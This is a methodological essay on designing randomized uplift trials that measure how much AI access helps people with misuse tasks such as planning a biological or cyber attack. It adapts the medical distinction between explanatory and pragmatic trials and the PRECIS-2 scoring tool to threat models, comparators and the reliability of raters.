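# Pragmatic and explanatory trial design in studies of AI misuse uplift

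## Efficacy, effectiveness and the study of AI misuse

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give one group the AI, withhold it from a comparable group, set both the same task and compare the results. Some use the method to study productivity in office work or programming. Misuse studies use tasks that stand in for serious harm, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a practice computer network.

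Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials, a design that medical researchers developed to compare treatments. The investigators randomly assign each participant to a group, or arm. As the number of participants grows, skill, motivation and prior knowledge tend to even out across the arms, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from whatever the investigators varied. Participants in the control arm do not get the AI being tested, but they can usually still use the ordinary internet. If 30 of 100 people with the AI finish the task and 20 of 100 in the control arm do, the uplift is ten percentage points.

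That control arm is hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that search engines may now show AI-written material to control participants, who can also open a commercial chatbot after hours.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organization RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has applied it to studies of how bad actors might use AI. OpenAI seldom uses the word, but has used it to mean improvement from one model version to the next. Uplift can also be zero or negative, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because some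 studies find that AI access does not improve performance.

AI companies and governments run uplift studies because testing a model alone doesn't show what people can do with it. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks by 2025, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. These figures don't show whether a person with little training could get the same work out of a model, or how much of it that person could have done with a search engine. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous output from a model, involves people, but Paskov and colleagues note that it often lacks the controlled comparison needed for a causal estimate. They interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one of the studies were randomized trials with a control arm, six concerned biology,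 and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants.

The results are relevant to decisions about releasing models. Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because, after its evaluations, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governments also want to know whom AI helps. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a 157-person trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND to learn how much AI helps attackers below expert level. For weapons, Gupta and colleagues (2026) say the policy question is whether a model materially increases a non-expert's ability to plan an attack, compared with public tools alone. They add that the results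 of existing studies are difficult to compare because the studies differ so much in their baselines, scoring and definitions of a non-expert.

Randomization shows what caused a difference within a trial, but not whether the same difference would appear elsewhere. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) note in *Making trials matter* that a trial can be free of bias and still have no relevance beyond its setting and participants. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies this point to AI-assisted diagnosis, where a successful trial supports the particular combination of model, clinicians and workflow tested, and extending the result requires further evidence. In misuse research, trial participants differ even more from the people of interest, because the participants are volunteers and the people of interest are attackers.

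### The radiotherapy example

Medical statisticians have debated this gap for decades, using terms that come from Schwartz and Lellouch's *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (1967). Schwartz and Lellouch argued that most trials of treatments were badly formulated because the investigators had not decided which of two quite different problems they meant to solve.

Their example is a drug that may make tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy. Patients take it for 30 days before starting radiotherapy, and the difficulty is what to do with the control arm during that time.

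In the explanatory design, the investigators want to know whether the drug does anything to the tumour. They make the control patients wait 30 days as well, so that radiotherapy starts on the same day in both arms and the drug is the only difference between them. In the pragmatic design, the investigators want to know which treatment a doctor should choose. They start the control patients' radiotherapy at once, because a doctor who was not giving the drug would have no reason to delay. The arms then differ in both the drug and the delay, which the investigators accept because any patient who gets the drug in practice will also get the delay.

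Some invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Say that 60 of 100 patients survive two years if radiotherapy starts at once, 45 if they wait a month with no drug, and 52 if they spend the month taking it. The explanatory trial compares 52 with 45 and finds that the drug saves seven patients in a hundred. The pragmatic trial compares 52 with 60 and finds that the drug regimen loses eight. Neither trial has made a mistake. The results are related by simple subtraction:

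pragmatic difference = explanatory difference − cost of the delay

or −8 = 7 − 15. The two trials point in opposite directions whenever the delay costs more lives than the drug saves.

If waiting never helps a patient, one trial can sometimes answer both questions. If the explanatory trial finds the drug no better than waiting, the drug regimen cannot beat immediate treatment either. Likewise, the drug must have an effect if its regimen beats immediate treatment in the pragmatic trial despite the delay. Any other result leaves the other trial's question open. Glasziou, Matthews and colleagues (2023), in *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*, point out that the effect of the delay is unknown, and that a trial with three arms, one for each treatment in the example, could answer both questions.

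Later writers described the distinction as one between efficacy, the effect of an intervention under ideal conditions, and effectiveness, its effect under usual conditions. Thorpe and colleagues (2009), in *A pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary (PRECIS)*, write that an explanatory trial tests whether an intervention *can* work and a pragmatic trial tests whether it *does*. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the two terms interchangeably in its guidance, a practice that Muthumaraswamy, Baggott and colleagues (2025) criticize in *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*.

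The same distinction can apply to uplift studies. A new AI model with strict safeguards (refusals and filters that limit harmful use) might help people considerably compared with a control arm that has no AI. But a real attacker who could not use the new model would turn to an older one that refuses less. Compared with a control arm that has the older model, the new one might show no uplift, or even negative uplift. The first comparison isolates what the new model contributes, while the second is closer to what its developer has to decide, which is whether releasing it makes anything worse.

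### When trial conditions mislead

*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* (Zwarenstein, 2016) compares two trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in patients who had just had a heart attack. Both trials used the same dose and reported in 1986. ISAM, the more explanatory trial, enrolled about 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals, excluded anyone over 75, accepted patients only within six hours of their first symptoms and gave the control arm a placebo. It found no statistically significant difference in deaths at 21 days. GISSI, the more pragmatic trial, took place in over 90 per cent of Italy's coronary care units, accepted patients up to 12 hours after symptoms began and excluded patients on only two grounds. Among its 11,806 patients, 10.7 per cent of those given the drug died within 21 days, compared with 13 per cent of the controls.

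This evidence is weaker than the radiotherapy example might suggest. ISAM had about a seventh of GISSI's patients, and a small trial can easily miss a difference of two percentage points, so the two results do not contradict each other. But GISSI could enroll so many patients partly because of its design, in which the organizers asked little of the hospitals and collected little data.

Trials run under favourable conditions can miss harm as well as benefit. Treweek and Zwarenstein describe a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, that excluded patients with recent heart trouble and followed the rest for eight months on average. More patients on rofecoxib had cardiovascular events, but observers attributed the difference to a protective effect of the comparison drug. The danger became undeniable, and the drug left the market, only after a later trial with longer follow-up and some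 patients at higher risk.

Trials run under ordinary conditions can also mislead. Singer and Vincent (2026), in *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, blame pragmatic design for many of the null results in intensive care. They cite three trials, with nearly 4,000 patients in total, that compared blood-pressure targets. The usual ward staff adjusted the treatment, none of the trials came close to its targets, and only one produced a clear difference in blood pressure between its two arms. A null result from such a trial is weak evidence about the treatment, because many patients never properly received it. Singer and Vincent would rather test an intervention under the best conditions first and then improve everyday practice to match. Defenders of pragmatic trials reply that results in ordinary practice are the ones that matter.

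Both sides of that argument apply to misuse research. People who have never used an AI model for laboratory work may use it badly, and a trial that gives them no help with it may find no uplift. That result could accurately reflect what most novices would achieve but still be a poor guide to what a patient one would achieve after six months' practice.

### Two meanings of "explanatory"

Writers on trials use "explanatory" in two senses, often without separating them. It can mean that a trial has favourable conditions, such as willing patients, expert staff and close supervision, or that it investigates why a treatment works. Armitage (1998), in *Attitudes in clinical trials*, combines both senses when he describes the explanatory attitude as an attempt to understand precisely the effects of treatments that doctors give under ideal conditions. For Singer and Vincent, explanatory trials determine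 "whether - and how" an intervention works. The ambiguity goes back to Schwartz and Lellouch, who called the explanatory approach "aimed at understanding" and also wanted patients in whom any difference was most likely to show.

The senses are distinct. The explanatory trial makes cancer patients wait a month without treatment only to isolate the drug's effect, and those conditions are far from ideal for them. Zwarenstein gives an older example, from Paris in the 1780s. Franz Mesmer, who treated the sick with what he called animal magnetism, proposed comparing his own patients with those of orthodox doctors. A royal commission was more concerned with whether the magnetism existed. It tested people who did not know when they were receiving the treatment, and found no evidence for the magnetism. Mesmer's patients may well have felt better anyway through the power of suggestion, which his comparison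 would have counted as part of the treatment.

Glasziou and colleagues give the more everyday example of choosing between taking an antibiotic twice a day and taking it four times. Four doses keep the drug level steadier, but patients are more likely to stick to two. Simply comparing the two schedules measures both effects together. To measure only the effect of the steadier level, investigators give everyone four pills a day, two of which are placebos in the twice-daily arm.

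Researchers could run an uplift study under the most favourable conditions possible, with thoroughly trained participants and the best available model with its refusals switched off, and record a large difference from the control arm without learning whether the model had supplied missing facts, caught mistakes or kept discouraged people going. To learn that, they have to study what participants asked and what they did with the answers, which they can do just as well with untrained people under ordinary conditions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues for this kind of understanding. PRECIS and its successor PRECIS-2, the usual tools for placing a trial between the explanatory and pragmatic poles, assess the trial's conditions, so a trial can be rated explanatory without showing how an effect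 came about.

### Whose usual conditions?

Schwartz and Lellouch presented their distinction as a choice between two kinds of trial, but conceded that most real problems contain elements of both. Armitage thought the two attitudes would usually compete within a single trial, because investigators like to pursue both aims at once. PRECIS-2 accordingly scores nine design choices separately, each from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). An uplift trial might be pragmatic in letting people use an AI model exactly as they would at home, but explanatory in seating them in a supervised room and grading a written plan instead of a real act. *The importance of decision intent* objects to classifying finished trials as pragmatic or explanatory by their scores alone, because what the investigators meant to decide also matters.

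Whether a design choice is pragmatic or explanatory also depends on who reads the result. Treweek and Zwarenstein describe a Dutch trial of online self-help for problem drinkers, which admitted only people with internet access. This was hardly a restriction in the Netherlands, where 88 per cent of people had access in 2007. But just under 30 per cent had it in Poland, so a Polish health official could reasonably have regarded the same trial as a test under special conditions.

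A medical investigator can observe usual conditions in a hospital ward or a doctor's surgery, but nobody can observe the ordinary setting of a biological attack. Doctors hope that a treatment will work, whereas AI developers hope that their models will not help an attacker. Treweek and Zwarenstein advise that when a treatment with a well-understood mechanism fails under ideal conditions, further trials are unnecessary, and that when it succeeds, a pragmatic trial should follow. By the same reasoning, a null result from a misuse trial under favourable conditions is more reassuring than one under ordinary conditions, provided that the trial was large enough and its conditions really did favour the AI. A positive result under favourable conditions would still not show how much a real attacker stands to gain. It therefore remains an open question whether an uplift trial should copy the best conditions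 that a determined user could arrange or those of the person most likely to try.

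## How PRECIS-2 describes a trial

Between 2005 and 2008, 25 trialists and methodologists developed the first version of the tool, PRECIS, which Thorpe and colleagues published in 2009. It was a wheel with ten spokes, each representing a characteristic of a trial, such as who may take part, how strictly practitioners must follow the protocol and how the investigators analyse the results (Bratton, Nunn and colleagues, 2012, *The value of the pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary wheel*). A team marked each choice on its unnumbered spoke, near the hub if it was explanatory and near the rim if it was pragmatic.

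Other researchers had cited PRECIS more than 300 times by the end of 2014, but users complained that it lacked a rating scale, that some domains overlapped and that the guidance was thin. Nobody had formally tested whether different people would rate the same trial alike. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) presented a revision that over 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers had helped develop. Of its nine domains, recruitment, setting and organisation were new, and users now scored each domain from 1 to 5. The revisers renamed or merged several older domains and dropped the two that described the comparison treatment, because they assumed that one arm would receive usual care.

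### From purpose to scores

A team using PRECIS-2 first states whether the trial's purpose is explanatory or pragmatic. For each of the nine domains, it then considers the most explanatory and the most pragmatic choice it could make. Next, it scores its actual choices and marks the scores on the wheel, leaving a domain blank if it is unsure. Finally, it compares the wheel with the stated purpose and changes the design where the two conflict.

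PRECIS-2 scores describe applicability, meaning how readily people can use a trial's result in a particular situation. A high score is therefore not a mark of quality. A trial with mostly 1s is well designed if its investigators wanted to give the treatment its best chance of showing an effect. Loudon and colleagues were worried about investigators who want to inform an ordinary medical decision but end up with an explanatory design by default. The scores also don't measure whether a trial's comparison is free of bias, which investigators have to check by other means.

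### The nine domains

| Domain | Very explanatory (1) | Very pragmatic (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility: who can take part? | Many exclusions, for example of people unlikely to comply or respond, or selection tests that usual care lacks | Anyone likely to receive the intervention in usual care |
| Recruitment: how do participants join? | Targeted letters, advertising and payments | Ordinary appointments at a range of clinics, with no special effort |
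| Setting: where does the trial take place? | A single centre, or only specialist or academic centres | The same kinds of places in which people will apply the results |
| Organisation: what staff and resources deliver the intervention? | Extra staff, training or equipment | Existing staff and resources |
| Flexibility of delivery: how much freedom do providers have? | A strict protocol, checks on providers and limits on other treatments | Providers decide the details, as they usually would |
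| Flexibility of adherence: how much freedom do recipients have? | Investigators monitor compliance, correct it and exclude people who fall short | No more than the usual encouragement |
| Follow-up: how closely do investigators track participants? | Frequent, long visits and extensive data collection | No more contact than in usual care |
| Primary outcome: what is the main measure? | A surrogate outcome (a measurable stand-in), an early measurement or a judgement by specially trained assessors | Something of obvious importance to participants |
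| Primary analysis: whose data count? | Only people who completed the trial or followed its protocol | Everyone, in the group to which they were assigned |

As with the Dutch trial of online self-help, the scores depend on where people will use the results. Narrow entry criteria usually lower the eligibility score, but a trial in myotonic dystrophy type 1, an inherited muscle disease, can require a genetic test and still be pragmatic, because most patients get their diagnosis from one anyway. A trial in a country's most specialized intensive care units has a pragmatic setting if the results are meant for those units, and a more explanatory one if they are meant for intensive care in general.

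Scores can also change while a trial is running. The investigators in an asthma trial at 53 general practices first recruited patients by postal questionnaire. Loudon and colleagues gave this a 2 for recruitment, partly because people who answer a questionnaire may be healthier and more motivated than those who go to a clinic. Too few patients joined, so the investigators also began recruiting at appointments, and the score rose to 3.

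Extra resources lower the organisation score unless they are part of the intervention. A network of ten academic centres that tested treatments for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, used additional staff and equipment and scored 1. Doctors later struggled to adopt one of its results in ordinary practice. If extra help is essential to a treatment, investigators can define it as part of the intervention.

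PRECIS-2 scores flexibility separately for the people who give the treatment (delivery) and the people who receive it (adherence). Raters leave the adherence score blank for surgery, because patients have nothing left to comply with after consenting to the operation. Delivery can be harder to judge. Loudon and colleagues gave a 5 to a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy in which selected therapists had regular training and supervision, and independent assessors checked that the therapy met a minimum standard. Another rater could reasonably have given a lower score, since Loudon and colleagues list monitoring of providers among the features that reduce it.

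The score for the primary outcome depends on what the trial measures and how. If a programme is meant to prevent falls among elderly people, the pragmatic outcome is the number of falls, and bone density is a surrogate. A trial in Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of the face, measured recovery of facial movement, which matters to patients, but it scored 1 because three experts graded photographs on a scale that general practitioners do not normally use.

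The pragmatic choice for the primary analysis is intention-to-treat, which counts all participants in the groups they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the study plan closely enough. One cholesterol trial left out patients who did not take their tablets, and scored 2 for its primary analysis.

### A scored example

The University of Aberdeen's *PRECIS-2 toolkit* contains a complete scoring of a British trial from 2013. Little, Moore and colleagues tested the advice doctors give to people with colds, sore throats, chest infections and similar illnesses, and reported the results in *Ibuprofen, paracetamol, and steam for patients with respiratory tract infections*. Staff at 25 general practices enrolled 889 patients and gave each a randomly chosen set of advice. The advice specified a painkiller (paracetamol, ibuprofen or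 both), whether to take it regularly or only when needed, and whether to inhale steam, which made 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups. Patients rated their symptoms in a diary, and the primary outcome was average severity on days two to four.

The trial scored 5 for eligibility. Anyone aged three or over with an acute respiratory infection could join, except for groups such as people with peptic ulcers, for whom ibuprofen is unsuitable. The scorers questioned the exclusion of visually impaired people, who would have needed help with the diary, but left the score at 5. Recruitment scored 5 too, because patients joined when they came to see a doctor or nurse about their illness. Setting also scored 5, because general practice is where people usually go for this advice.

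Organisation scored only 3. Patients received information sheets that they would not normally get, and the trial needed more staff to collect the diaries.

Both kinds of flexibility scored 5. For delivery the scorers wrote only "Full flexibility". For adherence, they noted that patients were free to ignore the advice and that nobody tried to make them follow it.

Follow-up had the lowest score, a 2. In usual care, doctors do not follow up a cold, and patients come back if they have problems. The trial's staff telephoned on day two or three to check that patients were managing the diary, posted a reminder if the diary had not arrived after two weeks, and then telephoned again if necessary. The primary outcome scored 5, since people with a cold care about how ill they feel, and the primary analysis scored 5 because it was by intention-to-treat. Little and colleagues had outcome data for only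 751 of the 889 patients, but missing data do not in themselves make a trial more explanatory or pragmatic.

The results show what a 5 for adherence can mean in practice. Ibuprofen, alone or with paracetamol, controlled symptoms no better overall than paracetamol alone, and neither steam nor regular dosing helped. But patients told to take painkillers regularly averaged 2.8 doses of paracetamol a day, compared with 2.4 among those told to take them as needed. The trial therefore shows that *advice* to take painkillers regularly makes little difference, but not whether regular doses would help people who really took them. An explanatory trial would have tried to find that out.

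Little and colleagues also thought the consent procedure and information sheets had probably made patients more compliant than they would be in everyday life. A high adherence score means the investigators did not enforce compliance, but participants may still behave differently because they know they are in a trial.

### Agreement between raters

In *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*, Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether different people give the same trial the same scores. Nineteen experienced trialists in seven countries each scored up to 15 trial protocols without discussion. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the trials rather than disagreement between raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement.

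In the main analysis of ten trials and 12 raters, the ICC was above 0.65 for seven of the nine domains and was highest for eligibility, at 0.89. It was 0.60 for recruitment and 0.57 for flexibility of adherence, and both confidence intervals extended almost to zero. Raters said the protocols contained too little information on these two domains. Among the seven raters who scored all 15 trials, the ICC was only 0.24 for adherence and 0.44 for primary outcome.

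These figures appear to describe the average of all the raters' scores, which is more reliable than any one person's. One confidence interval, for seven raters, extends down to −0.54, whereas the ICC for a single rater out of seven cannot fall much below −0.17. Statisticians convert one kind into the other with the formula

single-rater ICC = R ÷ (k − (k − 1) × R)

where R is the ICC for the average and k is the number of raters. With 12 raters, 0.89 for eligibility becomes about 0.40, and 0.60 for recruitment becomes about 0.11. If this reading is right, one person's score for a trial is a rough judgement, even in the best domain.

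Other studies support that view. In *Retrospective use of the pragmatic explanatory continuum*, neither single reviewers nor pairs who agreed on a joint score could rate published trials reliably, although a three-point scale seemed to work better. Even people who know a trial well are not very consistent. Lipman, Loudon and colleagues (2017), in *Framing the conversation*, had the lead investigators of five trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health score their own trials twice, 14 months apart. The investigators changed 24 of the 45 scores, but only three of the changes reflected a change in the trial. Neta and Johnson (2018), in *Informing real-world practice with real-world evidence*, recall that raters of five other trials gave widely different ratings despite training and detailed information, partly because they disagreed about what usual care was.

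The developers reply that they made PRECIS-2 for teams to use while designing a trial together, and that scoring strangers' protocols alone is a much harder test. The 2017 validation study cites a team of seven who rated their own trial with the original PRECIS and agreed more closely after discussing it. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 1.16 points before the discussion and 0.61 afterwards.

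The validation study also tested whether the scores could distinguish pragmatic trials from explanatory ones. Two of the developers sorted the 15 trials into "more pragmatic" and "more explanatory", agreeing on 12 before discussing the rest. The researchers then calculated how often a domain's score would rank a more pragmatic trial above a more explanatory one. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. The domains' results ranged from 57 per cent for organisation to 75 per cent for primary outcome, and the study's abstract describes every domain as better than chance. But with only 15 trials, the confidence interval for each of the nine domains included 50 per cent, so the study does not establish whether the scores can distinguish the two kinds of trial.

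### Criticisms and replies

PRECIS-2 has no separate score for what the control arm receives or for blinding (keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment), because its developers dropped the comparison domains. A placebo-controlled trial could therefore score 5 in many domains, even though no doctor would knowingly choose between a drug and a dummy pill. In 2020, Dal-Ré and colleagues proposed that reviewers automatically class any trial as fully explanatory if it had a placebo, blinded participants or providers, or a single centre.

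In *PRECIS-2 for retrospective assessment of RCTs in systematic reviews*, Zwarenstein, Thorpe and colleagues accepted part of this and proposed a tenth domain for the comparator, with usual care at the pragmatic end and placebo with blinding at the explanatory end. But they rejected classifying a whole trial by a single feature. If a new drug is expensive and patients report the outcome themselves, a health service might want to know that the benefit exceeds the placebo effect before paying for it, and a placebo-controlled trial would inform that decision directly. Similarly, a single-centre trial is useful to decision-makers at that centre or a very similar one.

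Some reviewers have since scored the comparator. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?* (2026), a review of 54 trials on age-related muscle loss, gave the comparator an average score of 2.83, close to the average of 2.93 across all ten domains.

Many reviewers also reduce the scores to one number. To assess whether the trials of psychological and psychosocial interventions for schizophrenia and psychosis included in British guidelines were pragmatic, one team averaged each trial's nine scores. They called a trial explanatory if its average was 2.5 or below and pragmatic if it was 3.5 or above. An average gives every domain equal weight, and Zwarenstein and colleagues know of no evidence on how much each should count. It can also hide the feature that matters most. The scores for the trial by Little and colleagues add up to 40, an average of 4.4. A trial that scored 1 because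 it used a surrogate outcome would have the same average if it scored 4 in one other domain and 5 in the remaining seven.

The developers of PRECIS-2 have not been entirely consistent about total scores. Zwarenstein and colleagues prefer readers to look at each domain separately, but they also explain how to calculate a total when some domains are blank. The toolkit used to recommend a score of 3 wherever a published report lacked the necessary information. Dal-Ré pointed out that this pulls scores towards the middle, and the developers agreed that reviewers should leave the domain blank.

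Domains often go unscored. In *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism*, Saesen, Depreytere and colleagues (2023) scored 42 trials of cancer treatments labelled "pragmatic" and could not score every domain for 24 of them. The median trial averaged 3.13 per domain, barely on the pragmatic side of the midpoint, and averages ranged from 1.57 to 4.44. Another team had scored 28 lymphoma trials without that label and found a higher median, 3.5, although it left out recruitment and adherence. The word "pragmatic" in a trial's title is thus a poor guide to its design. Saesen and colleagues want investigators to publish their own score for each domain and the reasons for it so that readers can check them. Neta and Johnson see value in that but warn that busy reviewers may struggle to interpret the numbers and that there is no agreed threshold for calling a trial pragmatic.

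### Trials whose participants are care providers

PRECIS-2 is harder to apply when the participants are doctors or nurses. In a trial that randomly assigns clinics to a course encouraging nurses to use a new asthma treatment, "adherence" could mean that nurses attend the course, that they give the treatment as taught, or that patients take it. *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021) introduces a separate version, PRECIS-2-PS (for "provider strategies"), to remove this confusion.

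It also has nine domains. One covers flexibility in the strategy aimed at providers, which in this example is the course. Another covers providers' freedom to adapt the treatment they give patients. "Implementation resources" replaces organisation, and "data collection" replaces follow-up. The primary outcome should matter to health professionals, who may care about their patients' health or their own job satisfaction. Norton and colleagues also advise investigators to describe how clinics already introduce new practices, since this is the baseline for most of the scores. They tried the new version on four trial protocols but have not formally tested its reliability.

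### Effect sizes along the continuum

Researchers often expect a treatment to look less effective as testing moves from ideal to ordinary conditions. Neta and Johnson call this loss a "voltage drop". If the loss were consistent, PRECIS-2 scores would help predict a trial's result.

Aves (2017), in *The Role of Pragmatism in Explaining Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Trials*, tested whether pragmatism explains why trials' results differ, using ten Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each review combined the results of at least ten trials and had an I² of at least 50 per cent, meaning that at least half the variation in results reflected real differences between trials rather than chance. Raters working in duplicate scored 128 trials, and Aves used regression to see how much of the variation within each review the trials' overall PRECIS-2 scores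 explained. Taking the scores into account changed I² by between 0.2 and 13.3 per cent, and Aves concluded that pragmatism did not explain why the results differed.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The reviews averaged 13 trials each, which is very few for a regression, and imprecise scores make any real relationship harder to detect. The main analysis also relied on a single overall score, which can hide the effect of one domain when others have no effect.

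*A review of trauma and orthopaedic randomised clinical trials* in leading medical journals found a lower average PRECIS-2 score in trials with statistically significant results (3.71) than in the others (4.4). Favourable conditions could explain this difference if they make effects larger or easier to detect. But significance depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect, and the more explanatory trials may have tested better treatments.

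A fairer test would compare trials of the same treatment at different points on the continuum. The two streptokinase trials nearly do this, but they differed too much in size for the comparison to be conclusive. None of this evidence supports reducing the result of an explanatory trial by a fixed amount.

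## What counts as realistic when the user is an attacker

PRECIS-2 scores a trial by how far it departs from usual care, and medical investigators can normally find out what that care is. For a Dutch trial described in *Cost-effectiveness of a nurse-based intervention (AIMS) to improve adherence among HIV-infected patients*, the investigators asked HIV nurses nine open questions about the support they already offered.

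Misuse has no equivalent of usual care, because biological attacks are rare and researchers can't survey the people who plan them, so they need a threat model instead. This is a stated account of who the attacker is, what they want, and what skills, resources and AI access they have. That attacker, working under their real conditions, becomes the reference user against whom raters can score each design choice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* supports this approach, describing uplift as poorly defined and hard to measure, but clearer once researchers specify the actor, motives and resources.

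Paskov and colleagues say the threat models behind misuse studies are often vague, and official rules do not always clarify them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must draw out a model's abilities in a way that matches both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use. The expected user of a public chatbot may be an ordinary person typing questions at home, while the potential misuse actors may include a team of trained scientists, so a single trial can't closely match both.

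### One trial, two reference users

In a hypothetical trial, 200 volunteers with no biology training work alone at home for two weekends, each writing a plan for a harmless stand-in task. Half can use a public chatbot with its normal safeguards, and the other half have only the internet. Nobody trains the volunteers or tells them how to use the chatbot. Experts grade the plans, and the researchers analyse all volunteers according to their assigned group.

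If the reference user is a lone novice with a public model, this trial is mostly pragmatic. It might score 5 for setting, organisation and both kinds of flexibility, and 4 for eligibility, because the volunteers have a novice's skills but not an attacker's motives.

If the reference user is a trained team with an unrestricted model, the same trial might score 1 for eligibility, organisation and flexibility of delivery, because the volunteers lack the team's training, colleagues and model. The setting score would also fall, since such a team would probably not work from home. The outcome and analysis scores would stay the same, because a graded plan is a surrogate outcome for either attacker and the analysis includes everyone in both cases.

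In a typical medical trial, low scores tend to reflect departures from usual care that favour the treatment, such as keener patients and more expert staff. Loudon and colleagues could therefore put "very explanatory" and "ideal conditions" at the same end of the scale. The low scores here are different because the volunteers in the imaginary trial are worse placed than the trained team. A low score for an uplift trial therefore needs a note on whether conditions were better or worse than the reference user's. Without one, a reader could mistake a trial run in poor conditions for one run in ideal conditions.

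### The domains translated

In the table below, access to AI is the intervention. The researchers who supply and configure the AI take the place of doctors, and the participants who use it take the place of patients. Norton and colleagues similarly reworded the domains earlier for trials whose participants are care providers.

| Item | Very explanatory (1) | Very pragmatic (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility: who can take part? | People selected for traits that the reference user lacks, such as skill with AI | People with the reference user's skills, knowledge and motives |
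| Recruitment: how do participants join? | Targeted invitations and payments | People take up the task unprompted, as an attacker would |
| Setting: where do they work? | A supervised room or specialist laboratory closed to the reference user | The places and equipment that the reference user would have |
| Organisation: what help and resources do they get? | Extra training, expert support, money or materials | Only what the reference user could obtain |
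| Flexibility of delivery: how do researchers provide the AI? | One fixed model and interface, with tools and safeguards set by the researchers | The models, tools and safeguards that the reference user would encounter |
| Flexibility of adherence: how freely do participants use the AI? | Researchers require its use, monitor it and correct it | Participants use it as much or as little as they like |
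| Follow-up: how closely and for how long do researchers observe? | Frequent checks and extensive recording over a short, fixed period | No extra contact, for as long as the reference user would spend |
| Primary outcome: what is the main measure? | A surrogate, such as a quiz score or a graded plan | The harmful result itself |
| Primary analysis: whose data count? | Only people who used the AI as instructed or finished the task | Everyone, in the group to which researchers assigned them |
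| Comparator: what does the control arm have? | Nothing, or a restricted set of tools chosen to isolate the AI's effect | Whatever the reference user would turn to without this AI, including older models |

The tenth item, the comparator, follows the proposal by Zwarenstein and colleagues. Loudon and colleagues say that if investigators alter how people deliver or follow usual care, it is no longer usual care and needs separate scores. Many people now use AI, so requiring a control arm to avoid all AI alters usual care in this sense. In *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?*, comparator scores varied more between trials than scores in any other domain except primary analysis.

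No misuse trial can score 5 on every PRECIS-2 item. Researchers have to advertise for participants and pay them, whereas real attackers act on their own initiative, and no researcher could ethically measure the real harm. The item on the primary outcome also has to change, because it is scored by how much the outcome matters to participants, and volunteers have no personal stake in a simulated attack. In an uplift trial, the outcome should matter to the attacker and to whoever decides whether to release the model.

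Nobody appears to have published PRECIS-2 scores for an uplift trial. The closest equivalent is in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which recommends that an abstract state whether a trial is a proof of concept or a test of efficacy, effectiveness or implementation. The scores for individual trials in the sections below are therefore new. No second rater has checked them, so they share the poor reliability of single-rater scores.

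### Present users and future users

A threat model also needs a date, because people are still learning to use AI. Paskov and colleagues explored this problem in interviews with 16 people in July and August 2025. They had approached 53, starting with researchers whose uplift studies they found in the literature and adding others whom interviewees suggested. Two people independently coded each transcript, and the team grouped the problems into nine themes. Later interviews added few new ones. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at American institutions. Only one worked for an AI company, so the developers' experience may be missing.

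Expert A, an interviewee from an independent research institution, said that people often conflate two questions: how well people can use AI for a task now, and how well they would perform if a company released the model and people then became much better at using AI over the next few years. Expert A said that people in safety work often want an answer to the second question, and wished that studies would separate the two more clearly.

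A trial with untrained volunteers can come close to the conditions of today's novice, who is the reference user for the first question. It is much less realistic for the second question, where the reference user is the same novice after years of practice. The second question is especially important for models that people can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies or add safeguards to them later.

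Researchers can train participants to try to imitate future users. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should have AI training or already be familiar with AI tools. But a few hours of training are a weak substitute for years of practice. Researchers could instead repeat the trial later, but they would have to recruit new participants, and the repeat would measure changes in people's skills along with any change in the model.

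The comparator changes over time as well. Another interviewee, Expert D, described a "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually rising reference point hides a large total change. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by three percentage points over the last, and developers always give the previous model to the control arm. After five releases the success rate has risen by 15 points, but no trial has found an uplift of more than three. Comparing a model with its predecessor suits a decision about one release, but measuring the total growth in risk requires a fixed comparator, such as the internet without AI.

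### What each result supports

Suppose participants are better trained, better equipped and more patient than any plausible attacker, and have a model without safeguards, but do no better than the control arm. If the estimate is precise, this null result is good evidence that the model gives attackers little help with that task. As Expert A warned, it does not show whether the model helps with other routes to the same harm.

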